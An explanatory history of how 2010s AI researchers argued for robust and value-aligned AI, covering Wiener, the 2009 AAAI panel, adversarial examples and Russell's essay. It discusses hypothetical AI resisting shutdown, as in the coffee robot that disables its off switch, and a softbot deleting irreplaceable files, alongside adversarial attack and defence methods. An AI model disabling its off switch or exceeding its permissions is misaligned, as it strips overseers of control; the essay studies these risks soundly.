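# Robust as well as capable: how leading AI researchers argued in the 2010s for changing the field's goals

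## Up to 2009: a field that measured success by capability

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computer science that tries to make machines do what takes intelligence in people, such as following speech, planning a route or diagnosing an illness. For most of the field's history, researchers judged their work by capability, meaning how well a system performs the tasks it is built or tested for. During the 2010s, several of the best-known researchers argued that this aim was too narrow and that the field should put comparable effort into systems that behave reliably and benefit people. Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard textbook, made the case in a series of essays. Thomas Dietterich, a machine-learning researcher at Oregon State University, made a rather different case as president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main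 learned society. In January 2015, thousands of people signed an open letter making a similar argument. Equally prominent researchers replied that the worry was premature, though they did not all mean the same thing by that.

### Agents, objectives and test scores

Both camps started from the same picture of an AI system. In that picture the system is an agent: it takes in information about its surroundings and acts on them. Its designer supplies an objective function, which attaches a number to every outcome according to how good the outcome is, and the agent picks the action with the best expected result. (Decision theorists call the objective a utility function; researchers who train systems by trial and error call it a reward.) Write U(s) for the value of outcome s, and P(s | a, e) for the probability of s if the agent takes action a, given evidence e. The agent chooses the a that maximises

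Σ P(s | a, e) × U(s), summed over all outcomes s.

The designer may choose a P that misdescribes the world or a U that misdescribes what people want. The agent can still compute the sum, and it will act on the result.

By the 2000s much of the field's daily work was machine learning, in which a system learns its behaviour from examples. The standard way to score a system was to set aside part of the data, train the system on the rest, and report how often it was right on the part it had not seen. This stopped researchers from being fooled by systems that had merely memorised their examples, and it let laboratories compare methods fairly. If future inputs come from the same source as the test data, the test average is also a fair estimate of future performance.

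But accuracy is an average. If one input in a thousand is of some unusual kind, a system that gets every such input wrong scores only a tenth of a percentage point lower than if it got them all right. A test set of a thousand examples would contain, on average, one such case. Inputs that never appear in the source of the test data do not affect the score at all, and neither does an opponent who picks inputs to cause mistakes.

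The test also misses a badly chosen objective, because the researcher uses that same objective to compute the score. Suppose the makers of a spam filter rate it by the share of messages it sorts correctly. On that measure, throwing away a job offer counts the same as letting through an advertisement. The filter can reach 99% and still infuriate its owner, and more test data would not expose the problem.

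Software engineers have two terms for this. Verification means showing that a system meets its formal specification. Validity means that a system that meets its specification also does what people wanted. A proof that the spam filter sorts 99% of messages correctly would verify it, but the filter still wouldn't do what people wanted.

### What "robust" means

Reformers wanted AI to be "robust" as well as capable, but they used the word loosely. To statisticians and most people in machine learning, a method is robust if noise or a few bad data points in its input don't change its output much. Dietterich used the word more broadly, for a system that stays safe and successful despite errors in its design, models or inputs, or mistakes by its users. The 2015 open letter called for AI that is "robust and beneficial", meaning that AI systems must do what we want them to do, so its definition also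 covers the choice of objective.

A system can meet one of these definitions without meeting the others. An agent that steadily pursues a foolish goal despite noisy sensors would meet only the statistician's. A driverless car that pulls over when it notices its map is wrong is robust in Dietterich's sense, even though its passenger wanted to get to the airport. Much of the misunderstanding in the following decade arose because people who agreed on one definition assumed they agreed on the others. Dietterich's is the most useful for following the argument because it covers ordinary engineering faults as well as mistaken goals, and doesn't require the system to always please its users.

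### The worry before 2009

Doubts about whether people could tell a machine what they really wanted are nearly as old as the field. Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), presented these doubts to a scientific audience at the end of 1959 and published them the following spring in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960). He started from checkers programs that learned to beat their programmers after 10 to 20 hours of play and instruction. He took this as proof that machines can escape their makers' effective control without being cleverer than people in general. Speed is enough, he argued, because people may not understand what a fast machine is doing until long after it has finished.

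In one of Wiener's examples, a manager programs a bottle factory for maximum output, and unsold stock bankrupts the owner before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. In another, generals train a machine for nuclear war on a war game, because there is no real experience to train it on. If the rules for winning the game differ from what the country wants, the machine may win on points at the cost of the country's survival. Wiener compared such machines to fairy-tale magic that grants wishes literally, and concluded that where people cannot intervene in time, they had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire".

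The argument assumes that people have stated their purpose incompletely and that they cannot step in before the damage is done. If either assumption is false, the harm stays small. An owner who counts his bottles every Friday, for example, loses only a week's production. Wiener pointed out that an off switch is not enough, because the operator also needs to know when to use it. The argument does not require superintelligence, a system that exceeds human ability in nearly all intellectual work, but later writers on both sides often conflated it with arguments that do.

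In 1994 two computer scientists at the University of Washington tried to turn the worry into a technical problem. *The First Law of Robotics (a call to arms)* (Weld and Etzioni, 1994) takes its title from Isaac Asimov's fictional rule that a robot may not harm a human being. The paper is about softbots, programs that act on a computer's files much as a robot acts in a room. In one example, a softbot told to bring disk use below 90% does so by deleting irreplaceable documents that nobody has backed up.

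As a remedy, Weld and Etzioni proposed letting the agent accept any plan that reached the goal and respected some constraints. They thought that writing down a full utility function and having the agent look for the best plan would take too much computation, since in the worst case the agent must examine every possible plan. They defined two kinds of constraint.

The stronger constraint, dont-disturb(C), requires every instance of the statement C that is true in the initial state W₀ to remain true in each later state of the plan, W₁ to Wₙ. The weaker constraint, restore(C), requires only that C hold again when the plan ends, so an agent may open a drawer if it closes it afterward. A dont-disturb constraint outranks the user's orders, which outrank a restore constraint. Dont-disturb forbids the agent from causing new violations but doesn't require it to fix existing ones. As a result, no set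 of dont-disturb constraints can contradict itself, whereas no general procedure can check for contradictions among rules that require a condition to hold throughout a period.

The planner enforces constraints while it is still building the plan. Suppose every document must either exist on disk or have a copy on tape, and the planner considers a command to delete a paper. It finds that the command would break the constraint if there is no tape copy, and then has four possible responses. First, it may go ahead if the harmful effect was already true at the start, which does not apply here because the paper exists. Second, if the effect follows only under some condition, it may arrange for that condition to be false, but deletion has no such condition. Third, it may add a step that removes the conflict, in this case copying the paper to tape first. Failing that, it must drop the command and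 look for another way to free up space. Checking each new action takes little computation, since the time is proportional to the number of the action's effects multiplied by the length of the constraint, but the authors admitted that the constraints could make the search for a whole plan much longer.

The method is neat, but it relies on three assumptions: the agent has complete and correct knowledge of its starting point, nothing else changes the world while it acts, and every action has predictable effects. Weld and Etzioni listed relaxing these assumptions as the most important open question. The method also protects only what someone thought to write down as a constraint. Weld and Etzioni doubted, too, whether an agent should protect people from themselves, which they guessed users would find extremely annoying.

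In his presidential address to AAAI in July 2008, Eric Horvitz, a researcher at Microsoft, argued against the assumption of complete knowledge. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Open World*, Horvitz (2008) wanted the field to move beyond "closed-world" methods, which treat the system's model as if it contained everything relevant. He asked for agents that could prosper even though their sensing, reasoning and representation of the world would always be incomplete. This was a case for better AI at least as much as for safer AI. Robustness and capability are less distinct than they sound, because an agent that cannot cope with what its model leaves out will also fail at its job.

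### The AAAI panel of 2008–09

During his presidency Horvitz also commissioned the Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures, a study of where the field might be heading, and chaired it with Bart Selman of Cornell University. The 25 members listed by AAAI were established figures in the field. They included Dietterich, Etzioni, Andrew Ng, Tom Mitchell, Barbara Grosz, Manuela Veloso, Peter Stone, Sebastian Thrun and the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden, but not Russell. The panel's broad brief included reviewing and responding to concerns that people might lose control of computer-based intelligences.

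Horvitz held the study as much in response to public talk about AI as to the technology itself. "Technologists are replacing religion," he told The New York Times in *Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man* (2009), comparing talk of superintelligent machines to talk of the Rapture. Such talk had become so prominent that he felt computer scientists would eventually have to make some statement. The ideas went back to the statistician I. J. Good, who in 1965 described an "intelligence explosion" in which machines design better machines, which then design still better ones. The computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge had popularised the idea as the "Singularity", and the inventor Ray Kurzweil was promoting an optimistic version of it.

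Members worked by email and telephone in three subgroups. David McAllester of the Toyota Technological Institute at Chicago led the one on the pace of progress and the problem of control, Milind Tambe led the one on the nature and timing of disruptive advances, and David Waltz led the one on ethics and law. In late February 2009, nineteen members met at the Asilomar conference centre in California. AAAI dates the meeting to 21–22 February, but the newspaper gives the 25th.

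Molecular biologists had met at the same place, Asilomar, in 1975 to discuss recombinant DNA, a new technique for moving genes between organisms. They had halted some of their experiments as a precaution, and the meeting led to guidelines under which the work resumed. Horvitz and Selman (2009), in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, an interim report dated August, acknowledged the symbolism of the location but saw limits to the comparison. They shared the biologists' idea of a scientist's social responsibility and hoped to write something as crisp as the 1975 report. But the biologists had faced a sudden new power in the middle of a moratorium, whereas AI was a field of "relatively graceful, ongoing progress" whose practitioners found the pace a little disappointing. Paul Berg, who organised the 1975 meeting, told The New York Times that scientists should talk to the public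 early, before the sides become entrenched as they had over genetically modified food.

Horvitz and Selman reported that the panel was sceptical overall about an intelligence explosion, a coming singularity, and large-scale loss of control of intelligent systems. The subgroup on control also recommended telling people outside the field that such outcomes were unlikely and explaining why scientists were comfortable.

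The same subgroup nevertheless saw value in more research on understanding and verifying the range of behaviours of complex systems, to minimise surprises. Horvitz gave more detail five years later, when he founded a century-long programme of studies at Stanford to succeed the panel. In *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence*, Horvitz (2014) recalled that members had reviewed modern, more formal versions of Asimov's laws, and he called for work that drew on theorem proving, decision theory and program verification. He also wanted systems that could recognise when they did not know enough to act and ask a person for help. This goes beyond verification in the usual sense, which for Wiener's bottle factory could mean just proving that it maximises output.

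The other two subgroups dealt with nearer-term problems, on which the panel was rather far-sighted. Horvitz and Selman described possible malware that would learn about individuals over long periods and then secretly act against them. They knew of no attempt to create such malware, but advised starting on defences before it appeared. They wanted machines that could explain their reasoning and uncertainties and hand control smoothly back to people. They asked who would be liable when an autonomous system did something costly that nobody had foreseen, and what it would mean for machines to display feelings they did not have. Mitchell told The New York Times that the meeting had made him want to speak out about how much personal data companies and others were collecting, which had not concerned him when he arrived.

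The interim report offers little support for its confidence about the longer term. The panelists had reviewed earlier writings on the intelligence explosion and on rules for autonomous systems, and they knew from experience that progress in AI was slow. Slow progress is evidence about timing, but it is much weaker evidence about Good's hypothesis, which concerns what happens once machines take over the design work from people. Horvitz and Selman identified no step at which Good's reasoning fails. They gave no probabilities and did not say how many panelists held each view. They also put no date on human-level AI, although one subgroup had "timing" in its title. Some panelists wanted a better definition of "intelligence explosion", and the chairs expected technical work to clarify how likely one was. It is hard to see how the profession could need that research and already be able to reassure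 everyone about the answer.

The word "overall" also covered some disagreement. Lance Fortnow, a theoretical computer scientist who knew several of the members, asked McAllester for his views that summer. Fortnow (2009) reported in *The Singularity* that McAllester, who chaired the subgroup on control, would not commit to a date but thought computers could outthink people within the next couple of decades and was certain they eventually would. McAllester expected people first to find that they could converse easily with computers. Later, he expected a computer to improve itself repeatedly, in what he called an AI chain reaction. Fortnow disagreed completely because he believed human beings are more than computing machines.

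Published criticism came in 2012, when Horvitz and Selman's *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* was reprinted with two replies in a collection of essays on the Singularity. Itamar Arel, a machine-learning researcher, read the report as a record of the field's disappointment. He thought the panel had confined itself to AI in its current narrow form because it had no breakthrough to examine. He believed that a breakthrough might come fairly soon, and mentioned deep learning, then a minority approach to machine learning, as one result of recent findings in neuroscience. He objected that the report made no attempt to suppose human-level AI possible and ask what would follow: how long people would have before they could no longer steer it, how to keep it out of hostile hands, and whether a conflict of interests could be prevented from ending in catastrophe. Arel offered no more evidence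 for a breakthrough than the panel had offered against one, but his complaint holds up anyway, because one can work through the consequences of an event while thinking it unlikely. Vinge was friendlier and agreed with the panel about collaboration between people and machines, which he considered the most important measure for a good outcome.

The full report had still not appeared at that point, three years after the meeting, and AAAI's page on the study offers only the interim report and a set of slides. A few pages by the chairs were therefore left to stand as the profession's considered view. In January 2015 the research agenda that accompanied the open letter cited the panel as a forerunner, which is fair on verification but rather generous on the rest. Selman, in *Intelligence Explosion*, recalled that the mood in 2009 favoured careful study without urgency, since the warnings came from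 outside AI and struck most members as alarmist. Five years later, he said, a good fraction of AI researchers felt differently, mainly because machine perception had finally started to work.

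## 2010 to 2014: machine perception improves, and proves easy to fool

Selman used "machine perception" to mean the ability of systems to recognise what was in a picture or a recording. The best-known advance came in a yearly contest built on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs that people had sorted into categories. Each program had to assign photographs it had not been trained on to one of 1,000 categories, and the organisers counted an error only if the right label was missing from the program's five best guesses. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto won with a program now called AlexNet. Its error rate was 15.3%, while the runner-up's was 26.2%.

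AlexNet is a neural network, a program made of many simple units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds up the results and passes on the total, usually after a simple adjustment. A training program measures how wrong the network's output is on an example (the loss, which is the objective function here). It then calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the loss (the gradient) and moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. After enough examples, the network labels pictures well without anyone having written rules for recognizing a dog.

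The contest's lowest error rate kept falling, to 11% in 2013 and 7% in 2014, according to *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019). By 2018 the best published network had an error rate of 4%.

### Why better vision changed expectations

In his slides for a conference in Puerto Rico in January 2015, Selman explained why better image labelling mattered for AI as a whole. Researchers had developed most of AI's techniques for reasoning, search and planning on the assumption that something else would "somehow" supply a description of the surroundings, but robots could not supply one. Even Stanley, a driverless car of 2005, drove "blind", as Selman put it. Once a system could produce the description from a camera, decades of existing techniques became usable in the real world, and Selman guessed that combining them with perception would be a game changer.

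The advance had also taken the field by surprise. The core ideas behind neural networks dated from the mid-1980s, but they had needed several orders of magnitude more computing power and data. Selman remarked that nobody had predicted the advance and that many researchers had moved away from neural networks in the meantime. This weakens the 2009 panel's main reason for calm, its members' experience of slow progress. People who did not foresee their field's biggest advance in decades have less reason to trust their sense of its pace, though they could be either overestimating or underestimating it.

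Selman also described commercial interest from Google, Facebook and Baidu on a scale unprecedented in the field, though he gave no sums. In *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, the published version of the agenda behind the 2015 open letter, Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016) described such investment as self-reinforcing. Once a technique is good enough to sell, even a small improvement in performance is worth a lot of money, so companies pay for more research.

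Selman's account is one participant's recollection, and he offered no survey to support his claim that a "good fraction" of researchers had changed their minds. He acknowledged that they had not agreed on what to do. He thought the field could agree on banning lethal autonomous drones, but that restricting the underlying technology, such as face recognition, which already existed, would be much harder. He preferred to build in safeguards, either provable limits on a system's behaviour or a separate module that monitors the system as it runs. He still counted common sense among the unknowns, and gave the example of a sentence about a large ball that crashed through a table "because it was made of Styrofoam". To understand it, a system has to work out whether the ball or the table was made of Styrofoam.

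### Pictures that look the same

At the end of 2013, a year before Selman spoke, a group that included Sutskever, by then at Google, reported an odd finding about the same kind of network. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) started from an assumption most people would make without noticing, that a network that labels a picture correctly will also correctly label any picture that looks identical.

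They tested this by searching for the smallest change that would make a network give a wrong label of their choice. Write x for the original picture, as a list of pixel values between 0 and 1, r for the change and l for the wrong label. An exact search was too hard, so they looked for the r that minimised

c × |r| + loss(x + r, l),

while keeping every pixel between 0 and 1. The first term penalises large changes, and the second is small when the network gives the label l. They adjusted the number c until they had a small change that still produced the wrong label. The search relies on the same kind of gradient as training does, except that the weights now stay fixed and the pixels move.

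The method worked on every network and every picture they tried. They made AlexNet label a series of photographs "ostrich", with an average distortion of 0.0065 on the 0-to-1 scale, or less than two of the 256 brightness levels in an ordinary digital image. They called such pictures adversarial examples, meaning inputs changed slightly, on purpose, to make a model get them wrong.

One small network misread 1.54% of the test digits in MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. Szegedy and colleagues reduced its accuracy on its training digits from 100% to zero with an average distortion of 0.065. Random noise at 0.3, more than four times as strong, caused errors on 4.3% of them. The network was robust in the statistician's sense, because it coped quite well with noise, but it had no resistance to changes chosen to fool it.

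The group also claimed that adversarial examples carry over from one network to another, even when the two were trained on different data. If so, an attacker could design them on their own copy of a network. To test the claim, the group split the 60,000 training digits in half and trained networks on each half. The results supported it, but mostly for somewhat larger changes. Small changes designed for one network raised the error of a network trained on the other half to only 5.9%, against 2.4% for random noise of the same size. When the group scaled the changes up to a distortion of 0.1, the error rose to 43%, while noise of that size still caused under 3%.

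Szegedy and colleagues suggested that a network with this weakness could still score well because the inputs that fool it might be extremely rare, yet lie close to virtually every ordinary picture, just as rational numbers make up a negligible share of all numbers but there is always one nearby. The researchers said they did not understand the matter deeply.

### How small changes add up

A year later, *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) proposed a simpler explanation for why neural networks were fragile. It argued that the networks were too simple, because their output responds to small changes in the input in a nearly linear way. Many people had supposed that the networks were fragile because they were so complicated.

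Take a model that just multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results, so that its score is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ. An attacker may change each input by at most ε, up or down. Changing input i by ηᵢ moves the score by wᵢηᵢ, so to push the score up as far as possible the attacker should raise every input with a positive weight by ε and lower every input with a negative weight by ε. In symbols, ηᵢ = ε × sign(wᵢ). Each input then contributes ε|wᵢ|, and if the average size of a weight is m, the score moves by

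ε × m × n.

Suppose the average weight has size 0.1 and the attacker may change each input by 0.01. With 10 inputs the score moves by 0.01 × 0.1 × 10 = 0.01, which will rarely matter. With 1,000 inputs it moves by 1.0, although no single input has changed by more than before. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out: if all 1,000 weights have size 0.1, they typically move the score by only about 0.03. This would account for the large gap between noise and deliberate attack. (The sum assumes that weights stay the same size as inputs multiply. If they shrink, the effect grows more slowly.)

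A neural network is not linear, but over a short enough distance one can treat it as if it were. Let J(x) be the loss on input x with its correct label. For a small change η,

J(x + η) ≈ J(x) + η · ∇J(x),

where the gradient ∇J(x) lists how fast the loss rises with each pixel. This has the same form as the linear model, with the gradient in place of the weights, and so the most damaging change is

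η = ε × sign(∇J(x)).

Goodfellow and colleagues called this the fast gradient sign method. It needs only one gradient calculation, whereas the earlier search needed many. They could change the label a successor to AlexNet gave a photograph by shifting each pixel by about the smallest step an 8-bit image can record.

On MNIST they allowed much larger changes, a quarter of the range from black to white, though people can still read the digits easily. A maxout network then got 89.4% of the digits wrong, with an average confidence of 97.6% in those wrong answers. An operator who checked only the doubtful cases would therefore miss most of the errors. The error rate of a much simpler model that told 3s from 7s rose from 1.6% to 99%. The method is exact for that model, so the result shows that adversarial examples do not require a deep network.

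By 2016 the explanation was generally accepted, according to *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016), but it has not held up so well under measurement. A network of this kind behaves linearly within certain regions of its input space, and its slope changes at the borders between them. If the explanation were right, a picture and its adversarial version should lie in the same region. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that they lie in different ones, and that the direction of the attack crosses significantly more borders than a random direction does. The fast gradient sign method works anyway, because it only needs the gradient to point roughly the right way. Theorists were still studying the problem in 2026, for instance in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*.

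### Training against an attacker

A fast attack also makes it practical to defend a network by attacking it during training and teaching it the right answers. Goodfellow and colleagues gave ordinary and attacked digits equal weight in the loss, and the maxout network's error on attacked digits fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Its error on ordinary digits also fell slightly. When it misclassified an attacked digit, its confidence still averaged 81.4%.

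Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, turned this into a precise goal. Ordinary training looks for the weights θ that make the average loss small. They looked for the weights that make the average *worst-case* loss small:

min over θ of the average, over examples (x, y), of [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

Here y is the correct label, L is the loss, and S is the set of changes the attacker may make, such as all those that shift each pixel by at most 8 brightness levels out of 255. The attacker looks for the change that maximizes the loss inside the brackets, and the trainer adjusts the network to minimize that maximum. If the whole expression is close to zero, no change in S will fool the network, whatever method the attacker uses.

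Nobody can compute the maximum loss exactly for a large network. Mądry and colleagues approximated it by taking many small fast gradient sign steps, moving back to the nearest allowed point whenever a step left the allowed set S. They restarted this attack from 100,000 random points around each of several pictures and found that it nearly always ended at about the same loss. This is decent evidence, though not proof, that no attack of the same kind is much stronger. The guarantee holds only if the attack finds the worst case.

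On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour pictures in ten categories, their network correctly classified 87.3% of ordinary pictures and 45.8% of pictures under their strongest attack. A network of the same design with ordinary training reached 95.2% on ordinary pictures, so the defence lowered accuracy on those pictures by about eight percentage points. The defence also required a large network, because small networks trained against the strong attack gave the same answer for every picture.

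Other researchers proposed defences that appeared to do better. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) tested nine that a leading machine-learning conference had just accepted. Their designers claimed that each could withstand an attacker who knew everything about the network, but none came with a mathematical proof. Seven relied on hiding the gradient, which made attacks that follow the gradient fail even though adversarial examples still existed. Athalye and colleagues broke six of the seven completely and the other partly, using changes to the input no larger than the defenders had assumed.

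One of their methods shows how weak the protection was. Several defences first clean up the picture with a step g that has no usable gradient, then pass it to an ordinary network. Because the cleaned-up picture g(x) is close to the original x, the attacker can run the defence as designed but calculate the gradient as if g did nothing. The resulting gradient is slightly wrong, but good enough that some of the defences fell to 0% accuracy.

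The two defences that did not hide the gradient both used adversarial training. In the new tests, the one by Mądry and colleagues remained 47% accurate, close to what they had claimed, and the other remained 15% accurate. Reviewers had accepted all nine defences. A researcher can measure accuracy by running a fixed test once, but a claim of robustness also covers attacks that nobody has thought of yet, and a defence's inventors are poorly placed to find them.

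### A fresh set of photographs

Most users arguably don't face anyone trying to fool their networks. Recht and colleagues studied this much gentler case by collecting a new ImageNet test set, following the original procedure as closely as they could. They drew photographs from the same website and a similar period, and gave paid workers the original labelling instructions. They chose 10,000 pictures, enough to measure a network's accuracy to within about a percentage point.

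Accuracy dropped by 11 to 14 percentage points. When only the first guess counted, the best network fell from 83% to 72% and AlexNet fell from 56.5% to 44.0%. Under the contest's rule, which allowed five guesses, the best network fell to about the level of 2013, a loss of roughly five years' progress.

The networks ranked in almost the same order on both tests, and each point gained on the old test corresponded to about 1.1 points on the new one. If researchers had tuned their networks to the old test set over the years, the newest networks should have lost the most, since their designers had had the longest to tune. Recht and colleagues concluded instead that the new pictures were slightly harder. All the pictures were correctly labelled and came from the same source, but keeping only the easiest, the ones that the most workers had agreed on, brought the scores back almost exactly to their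 old level.

This is a case of distribution shift, a difference between the data a system was trained on and the data it encounters in use, and the shift here is about as small as anyone could make it. The result partly supports both sides of the argument about the field's goals. The contest had correctly identified the better networks, and the more accurate ones lost less accuracy, as researchers who expected reliability to come with capability would predict. But accuracy fell even on photographs that were meant to match the originals, so a reported 83% is a poor guide to how often a network will be right on other data.

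### Image robustness in 2026

Researchers now compare defences on RobustBench, a public leaderboard. Its organisers set it up because, after more than 2,000 papers, it was still unclear which approaches worked. RobustBench tests each network with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared RobustBench's 186 robust models with ordinary ones. The table shows the leading models alongside the figures from 2017.

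| Pictures | Source | Largest change per pixel | Accuracy on ordinary pictures | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2017 | Mądry and colleagues | 8/255 | 87.3% | 45.8% |
| CIFAR-10, best to date | Bunzel | 8/255 | 93.6% | 75.3% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 categories), best to date | Bunzel | 8/255 | 75.1% | 44.8% |
| ImageNet, best to date | Bunzel | 4/255 | 78.8% | 62.1% |

That is real progress on CIFAR-10, and the comparison probably understates it, since the newer figure comes from a more varied set of attacks. But the best defence still fails on about a quarter of attacked pictures in a task with only ten categories. The newest entry on the leaderboard dates from 2024, so the record has stood for some time. Sources disagree about who holds it. Bunzel ranks a model by Amini and colleagues first, while *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) ranks one by Bartoldson and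 colleagues first.

Robust models are also still less accurate on ordinary pictures. On ImageNet, where Bunzel could match every robust model to an ordinary one of the same design, the robust models were on average 8.5 percentage points less accurate. The most robust of them was 12.2 points less accurate than the best ordinary model of any design. A company that worries more about mistakes than about attackers therefore has little reason to use a robust model.

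Ordinary training has not solved the problem. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), a comparison of image classifiers, found that AutoAttack reduces the accuracy of nearly all models without special training to below 10%. It also cites the criticism that AutoAttack can alter pictures enough to make the tampering easy to detect. This may make the attack less dangerous in practice, but only if defenders check for tampering. Large language models have a comparable weakness, since people can still find wordings that get past the safeguards trained into them.

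### Which evidence moved the leaders?

The documents from the Puerto Rico conference don't support the idea that researchers began to call for robustness because they saw their new systems fail. The timing would fit that explanation, since Szegedy and colleagues published a year before the conference and Goodfellow and colleagues a few weeks before it.

Neither Selman's slides nor the paper by Russell, Dewey and Tegmark mentions adversarial examples. The paper lists image classification among AI's "remarkable successes", and it appeared in a magazine at the end of 2015, which left time to add a mention. It defines security as preventing "intentional manipulation by unauthorized parties", which would cover altered images. But its short-term section on security discusses bugs that let intruders into a computer, the use of machine learning to detect intrusions and malicious software, and how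 networked systems should decide which others to trust. The long-term section adds "containers" for AI systems that might behave badly.

Russell and colleagues made two remarks that concern the weakness the experiments had exposed, but they presented both as matters of theory and cited none of the experiments. On verification, they observed that the mathematical guarantees for machine learning mostly assume that all examples come independently from one unchanging source, an assumption they called somewhat unrealistic. On long-term validity, they asked how a system's learned version of a human concept would carry over to radically new contexts.

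The paper's omission of adversarial examples is weak evidence about what people knew. It presents its topics only as examples, and Dietterich, whom it thanks for feedback, later made failures on unfamiliar inputs central to his own case. Still, if adversarial examples had been what alarmed the leading figures, the section on security would probably have mentioned them. More likely, they were responding to the field's success. Systems were starting to work, companies were putting them to use, and an old worry about giving machines the wrong purpose had become more pressing.

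A network that labels a photograph of something else "ostrich" is failing at its task, whereas Wiener's bottle factory ruined its owner by succeeding at its task. A perfect defence against altered pictures would therefore not have answered Wiener, and the lack of one does not prove him right. The two problems overlap in that both involve the choice of objective. Ordinary training achieves its objective of a low average loss, and Mądry and colleagues made progress on altered pictures only by changing the objective function.

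## 2014: Stuart Russell's argument for changing the goal of the field

Stuart Russell returned to Wiener's problem in a short comment on a website. In November 2014 Edge, an online magazine of science and ideas, published *The Myth Of AI* (Lanier, 2014), a talk in which the computer scientist Jaron Lanier compared belief in intelligent machines to a religion. Edge invited replies of up to 500 words, and Russell's was called *Of Myths and Moonshine*. He conceded that many arguments for worrying about AI were poor, especially those that relied on ever faster chips or on machines spontaneously becoming conscious and evil. He thought a better argument remained:

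1. AI research tries to improve the quality of decisions, as judged by whatever utility function the designer supplies.
2. The function may not match the values of the human race, which are very difficult to pin down.
3. Any sufficiently capable system will tend to keep itself running and to gather resources, because both help it carry out its task.
4. The field should therefore change its goal from pure intelligence to intelligence that is "provably aligned with human values".

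Russell used the term "value alignment problem" for the task of making a system's objective match what people want. None of his premises was new, but Russell, a co-author of the field's standard textbook, was now stating them as a criticism of the field. FHI, the Oxford institute founded by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, quoted the premises on its website as a description of its own position.

Russell didn't think we needed proof of disaster, only a convincing argument that the possibility was more than infinitesimal. Meeting that low standard would justify paying some people to study the problem, but hardly changing the goal of an entire field. His second reason doesn't depend on disaster. Even fairly unintelligent systems that work among people need a decent grasp of what people want.

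### How far the premises go

Russell's description of the field is the least controversial step in his argument. In another essay for Edge, he distinguished being better at making decisions from making better decisions. Researchers improve the search, learning and perception that raise a machine's score on its utility function, but like economists and statisticians, they leave the choice of that function to somebody else. If a machine then turns all the matter it can reach into paper clips, they can say that its decisions were great and only the utility function was wrong, an excuse that Russell said nobody would accept from a person.

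The claim that a stated objective may not match human values perfectly is also easy to accept, since hardly any objective does. Most mismatches are only a nuisance. To argue that a mismatch could be catastrophic, Russell needed to show, as Wiener had, that a machine pursuing an incomplete objective can do great damage and that people may be unable to stop it in time.

Russell uses the premise about self-preservation to argue that people may be unable to stop the machine. The premise comes from Steve Omohundro, who argued in 2008 that staying in operation is useful for almost any goal. Suppose a robot's only objective is to deliver a cup of coffee, and there is a 5% chance that someone will switch it off on the way. If nothing else can go wrong, disabling the switch raises the chance of success from 95% to 100%. A robot that maximises this objective will disable the switch, although nobody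 gave it a fear of death. For the same reason, it would take a spare battery from another machine if the battery raised its chance of success at all.

The argument holds only if the robot can represent its own off switch and has an easy way to interfere with it. A network that only labels photographs cannot do this, and a robot that needs an hour to disable the switch would do better to deliver the coffee. Russell allowed for such cases with the words "sufficiently capable", but he did not say how capable a system would have to be.

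The word "provably" in his conclusion is harder to defend. A proof needs a formal statement of what people value, and Russell had just called human values very difficult to pin down. Engineers might verify that a system serves some model of human values, but the model could still be wrong. Russell seems to have seen the difficulty. In *AI: The Story So Far*, his slides for a later talk, he proposed "provably beneficial" AI, with an asterisk on each word.

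### Fusion and moonshine

Russell compared alignment with containment in nuclear fusion, where researchers must confine fuel hot enough for atomic nuclei to merge. Fusion researchers treat containment as part of their work, and nobody accuses them of opposing technology when they raise it. He wanted AI researchers to think of alignment the same way.

Russell's argument is persuasive about who should do the work, but much weaker as a prediction that they will do it. A fusion reactor that cannot contain its fuel produces no useful power, so its builders have to solve containment before they can sell anything. A badly aligned AI system, however, may sell very well. For example, a video service that keeps people watching when they would rather have slept earns money from every extra hour. Russell expected commercial pressure to help, because domestic robots and driverless cars must share a good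 deal of the human value system, but it only corrects mistakes that customers notice and mind.

The essay's title comes from the physicist Ernest Rutherford, who on 11 September 1933 called the hope of extracting power from atoms "moonshine". The next day, according to Russell, Leo Szilard thought of the neutron-induced chain reaction while crossing a road near Russell Square in London. Russell concluded that someone may think of a way to do something only hours after an expert calls it impossible.

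The story shows that an eminent scientist's denial doesn't settle the matter. It can't show how often such denials turn out to be wrong, because Russell chose this one for having been wrong. Estimating that would require collecting confident denials of all kinds, including those forgotten because nothing happened, and counting how many held up.

The hours also cover only the time it took Szilard to have the idea. He did not demonstrate neutron-induced fission in uranium until 3 March 1939, five and a half years later. He recalled going home that night with little doubt that the world was "headed for grief". Russell put this remark directly under the 1933 date on his slides, which makes the events look even faster than they were.

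Russell himself wrote that none of this proves AI will end the world. The story is a fair answer to people who are certain there will be no danger for centuries, but it doesn't help anyone decide whether the chance is 1% or 50%.

### When an objective leaves something out

Russell's essay explains why an incomplete objective might do serious damage. When a system's objective depends on only k of the n variables that describe the state of the world, he argued, the system will often push the other variables to extreme values. If people care about one of those variables, they may hate the result.

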